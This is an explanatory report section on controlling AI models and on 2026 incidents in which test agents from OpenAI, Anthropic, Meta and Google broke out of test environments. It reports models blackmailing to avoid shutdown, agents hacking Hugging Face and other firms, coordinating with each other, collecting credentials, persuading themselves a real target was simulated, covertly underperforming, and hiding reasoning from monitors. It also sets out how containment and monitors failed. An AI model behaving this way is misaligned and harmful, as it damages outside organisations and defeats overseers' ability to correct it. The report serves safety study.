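One of their examples acts between layers. A sensor estimates some feature of the text, such as how negative it is, from the list of numbers h that one layer passes to the next:

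reading = w · h + b

Engineers find w and b from labelled examples. The controller does nothing while the reading stays within an allowed range. If the reading goes above the upper limit, the controller adds the smallest change to h that brings it back:

change = (limit − reading) × w / ‖w‖²

Suppose h is (3, 1), w is (2, 1), b is 0 and the limit is 5. The reading is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, which is 2 above the limit. Since ‖w‖² is 2² + 1² = 5, the change is −2 × (2, 1)/5 = (−0.8, −0.4). The corrected list is (2.2, 0.6), and its reading is 5.

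In tests on the language model Llama-3-8B, this method made text less negative while keeping it about as natural as before. In a simulator, it also slowed a robot without making the robot fail more tasks. Neither result required retraining.

But the formula controls the sensor's reading, which may differ from what people care about. If the sensor misses a sarcastic insult, the controller will let it through. The comparison with jet engines is weakest here, because engineers know that temperature matters and can measure it, while nobody has a reliable way to measure harm. Models also learn, unlike engines, so if developers trained a model with the controller on, it might learn to express the same negativity in ways the sensor doesn't detect.

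Amo Alonso and Pavone say their framework is far from finished. Nobody has combined controllers for all four processes, and a correction in one could disturb another. They consider the model's exchange with the outside world the hardest to control, because a controller there can observe only what the model does, not the process behind it. They would use that controller as a last line of defence.

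### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Developers shape models' behaviour mostly through training, so it matters how well that training generalises to new situations. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very unethically in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models did this.

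They mainly blame a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the training was ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas the model used tools and acted on its own. They think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. The table shows how often it afterwards chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, averaged over three fictional scenarios.

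| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations that advise a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The first examples showed the right action in almost the same situation as the test, but they helped little. Explaining the reasons for the action helped much more. The advice conversations were the most striking success, because the AI in them had no tools and faced no temptation. They matched the best other result with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

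The quality of the advice mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to agree with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement remained when they put similarly trained models through reinforcement learning.

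Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the documents a model was trained on earlier can change what it learns from later examples of good conduct. Two models with identical final training adopted different values because developers had first trained them on different documents about how they should behave. This makes it hard to predict a model's behaviour from its final training alone.

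Some fixes also carry over to other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, so the study doesn't show that agents could correct a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

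Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that narrow training can produce narrow results. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training. Kutasov and colleagues' successes show that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, but not that it usually does. They also ran most of their experiments on models that are now old, and they admit that they don't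 fully understand why some methods work. So developers can't yet assume that a training method that worked for one problem will work for the next.

### The leading models of 2026

Leading models can carry out much more demanding requests than the small models in GenCtrl. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades software changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%.

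On these tests, the client still gets acceptable work less than half the time. The scores don't show whether an agent lacked the skill, misunderstood the request or ignored part of it, and only the last two are failures to follow instructions. More capable models will probably fail less often from lack of skill or misunderstanding, but extra skill may not help when a model understands an instruction and disregards it.

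In November 2025, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) called most models of the time "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but remained very worried about future ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

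On shutdown, Kutasov and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of their tests, which include the blackmail scenario. That is a large improvement on Claude 4. But a model could avoid blackmail and still delay a shutdown or keep working after an order to stop. Anthropic had also published the scenario, so Opus 4.5 may have been trained on descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the score does not guarantee safety in other situations.

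Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes all such figures harder to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit that examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, investigators found signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this influenced a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

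A model that treats a situation as a test may behave better, as Bostrom feared, but it may also act recklessly because it treats nothing in it as real. Researchers could check for both effects by varying how much the same scenario looks like a test and comparing the results.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable check on models. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the text may miss more of what led to an action. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that some models have covertly underperformed on certain work, so a poor result doesn't always mean a model lacked the ability.

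### Unreliable control and absent control

Control is unreliable if people get what they ask for only some of the time, and absent if nothing they do can produce it. Most of the results above show unreliable control. The small language models responded to requests for formality, though inaccurately, and extra training made Claude's misbehaviour much rarer but did not rule it out.

The clearest lack of control in GenCtrl is over how vivid a picture's colours are, but anyone can adjust that afterwards in a photo editor. People who can't control a model through prompts may therefore still control the result by editing the model's output or adding other software around the model.

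Retrying can also make up for unreliable control. Suppose a model writes a sentence of the right length one time in five, and a program counts the words. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Retrying doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, or if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one.

A system can refuse a user's request and still be under its developer's control. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5.1, for example, deliberately block some harmless cybersecurity requests because the company wants a wide safety margin.

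How much reliability people need depends on how much harm a mistake can do. An agent that follows 99% of its instructions will fail to follow about five in every 500. If it drafts letters, someone can correct the five bad ones before they go out. If it moves money or deletes files, a single failure may do damage that nobody can undo, so people need a barrier outside the model that stops the action in time.

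## Have current models stayed inside their test environments?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' computers during tests, when barriers outside the models failed to contain them.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures were about tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers run these tests before release to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they switch off many of the usual safeguards during testing so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The test environment is then almost the only protection for everyone outside it.

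### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In the most serious case, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret text. OpenAI believed that the agents were in a "highly isolated environment", with no direct internet connection and only an internal service for installing software packages. The agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in that service and searched for the test's answers.

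OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another, shared discoveries and divided up the work. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

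The break-in didn't even earn the agents extra points. Most of them already had the flag, but they continued to attack Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the test also checks how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grading program didn't check this.

OpenAI blames the behaviour partly on tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Training had also rewarded some similar cheating. A few agents refused to take part, and one described the others' actions as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

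Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group. This fits Bostrom's claim that many different goals lead to the same subgoals. But the agents' task was hacking, which normally involves collecting credentials, so this is weaker evidence than if they had been repairing a payroll program.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Agents first reached the internet on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity within days. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, and agents were online again the same day.

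Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion on its servers, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after agents first got online, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first results on 30 July. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

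All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic believed the exercises had no internet connection, and Claude was told so in the prompt. But a misconfiguration had left them connected, so the models didn't have to break through any barrier to get out.

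| Model | Harm outside the exercise | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | Broke into outside organisations' systems | Tried to abort the task, was unable to, and attacked |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Took credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
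| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model, one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica at first, then stopped on realising that the target was real |

No person stopped any of these attacks at the time. The security systems of PyPI, the public library of Python software, removed the package Mythos 5 had uploaded after about an hour. The research model ended its own attack. Anthropic could reach only two of the companies affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

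Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that they had no internet access. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the rest of the task, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue, and its conduct as reckless.

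The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the incident from different points. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that Claude pursued a goal of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

In a British case from the same summer, Mythos 5 misused internet access that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The case was therefore a failure of control but not of containment.

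Meta and Google have also confirmed break-ins by their models. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). With cases at four developers, one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. There may be more cases, since Anthropic found its own only because it checked for them in response to OpenAI's disclosure.

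### A second escape at OpenAI

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing some of its training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, announced stronger monitoring and security. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the network filter of a restricted training environment and reached the internet. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

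OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

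If the September alarm had led to an immediate order to stop, a halt within 35 seconds would have cut the model's time online from about two and three-quarter hours to less than 16 minutes. A fast halt would have helped much less in the summer, when staff saw an alarm and decided not to stop the test. To address that weakness, OpenAI's August report sets a new rule that staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

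OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks meant to be isolated among the findings. Such holes in a hardened environment are worrying, but it is much better that OpenAI's own testers found them. A test like this can't show that no holes remain, and a future model may find some that today's models miss.

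Offline training also has limits. Customers want agents that can use the web, so developers will eventually connect most models to the internet and again face Bostrom's trade-off between isolation and usefulness.

### Would better engineering have prevented the failures?

Better engineering would have prevented at least four of the six main cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. All four of Anthropic's incidents depended on a connection that should have been off, and someone could have discovered this by testing it before the exercise. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

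OpenAI's two cases are harder to classify. The agents exploited weaknesses that engineers had missed, and any weakness is easy to call an engineering mistake in hindsight. A fairer test is what precautions available at the time would have achieved.

In July, OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on this test. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. In September, a working shutdown system would have saved two and a half hours. These precautions might well have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but they would not have removed the flaws that let the agents out.

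A routine check would have prevented four of the six failures, and precautions would perhaps have made the other two much less harmful. Six cases are too few for a reliable percentage. The share of failures that simple precautions could prevent will probably fall as engineers fix the simple faults, because the remaining escapes will be those that take skill.

A monitor that relies on a model's own account of events can fail at the same time as the model. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its incidents, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated.

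### How much do clean test runs prove?

Suppose that a developer repairs its test environment and then sees no escapes. If each run has a probability p of an escape, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If p is the escape rate per run, the chance of seeing no escapes in n runs falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the escape rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 clean runs the limit is 0.03%, and at that rate a million further runs would produce about 300 escapes.

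A tester could easily miss a break-in rate that matters. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a tester would have a 65% chance of seeing no break-ins in 10,000 runs.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every escape. If they notice only half, the limit doubles, to 0.06% for 10,000 runs. Anthropic's first search missed the records that contained the fourth incident. A much wider search covered 481 million records. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no further case as serious. This is reassuring about the past, to the extent that the filter and Claude can recognise a break-in.

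The weakest assumption is that runs are independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. Suppose a developer's 10,000 clean runs consist of ten exercises repeated 1,000 times each, and an escape depends on whether the exercise has a hidden fault. The developer then has only ten independent tests. Even if none of the ten exercises has a fault, up to 26% of similar exercises could have one, at the same level of confidence.

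Runs also stop being independent when agents learn from each other. At OpenAI, when one agent found a way out, every agent that read the messages could learn it, so a single success could lead to many escapes. Training can have a similar effect. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surroundings became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model, so clean results from early in such a run are weak evidence of how the model will behave by the end.

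Each new model needs new tests for the same reason. In an Anthropic simulation with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did better, but a later one could do worse. Escape is even harder to predict when an agent searches for weak points, because its chance of escaping can jump from almost zero to near certainty once it finds one.

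### Calls to disconnect the models

In October 2026, 406 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking developers to immediately isolate powerful models from outside networks. ВолиньPost's *«Хрещені батьки ШІ» і 406 науковців закликали негайно відключити штучний інтелект* reports that the signatories consider companies' voluntary commitments inadequate. They want independent oversight and an international body to set containment standards, and they warn that future incidents could do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

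*AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports a demand to keep advanced models with strong hacking abilities offline, in the words of its headline, "Until They Are Proven Safe". If that meant a mathematical proof, the models would stay offline indefinitely. No current method can prove a large language model safe, so a workable rule needs a lower standard of evidence.

OpenAI has started to describe such a standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it released in September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

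The scientists' case for isolation is strong for models in training and testing. Every incident at OpenAI and Anthropic that began with an unintended connection happened at those stages, and a practice target rarely needs the real internet. The case is weaker for released products, because disconnecting them would remove much of what customers pay for, and they run with the developer's full safeguards.

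Some of the developers' staff doubt that those safeguards will be enough. Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

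OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. "Many employees" is not a measurement, but those employees have seen tests that the public hasn't. Unreleased research models drove the Hugging Face attack and escaped in September, which supports Anthropic's point about internal models.

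### Published weights

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and restricted access to its research model. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the copies, but a developer that publishes a model's weights loses that control.

A trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, make a two-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone who downloads the file can copy it, share it and run it on a computer that the developer has no connection to. The developer can delete the original and ask websites to remove their copies, but it can't find or erase the copies on private drives. An order to halt the model works only on machines that the developer or a cooperating company controls.

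A published model can't be recalled, however capable it is. This applies to a program that sorts holiday photographs as much as it would to a superintelligence. Neither has to escape, because people copy and share the file themselves. A model's ability determines how much harm the copies could do. Its size limits who can run them, since a trillion-parameter model needs far more computing power than a laptop has, but anyone can store a copy until computing becomes cheaper.

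Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the safeguards that would have helped in 2026. Monitors, filters and limits on tools are part of the software around a model, and people who run their own copy can leave them out. They can also train the model further so that it refuses less. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as its July agents.

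Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face's team used them to contain the July attack and reconstruct what happened, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that every defender should have broad access to AI. These benefits may justify publishing many models, but developers can't withdraw a model once it is published, so they have to test it for dangerous abilities first.
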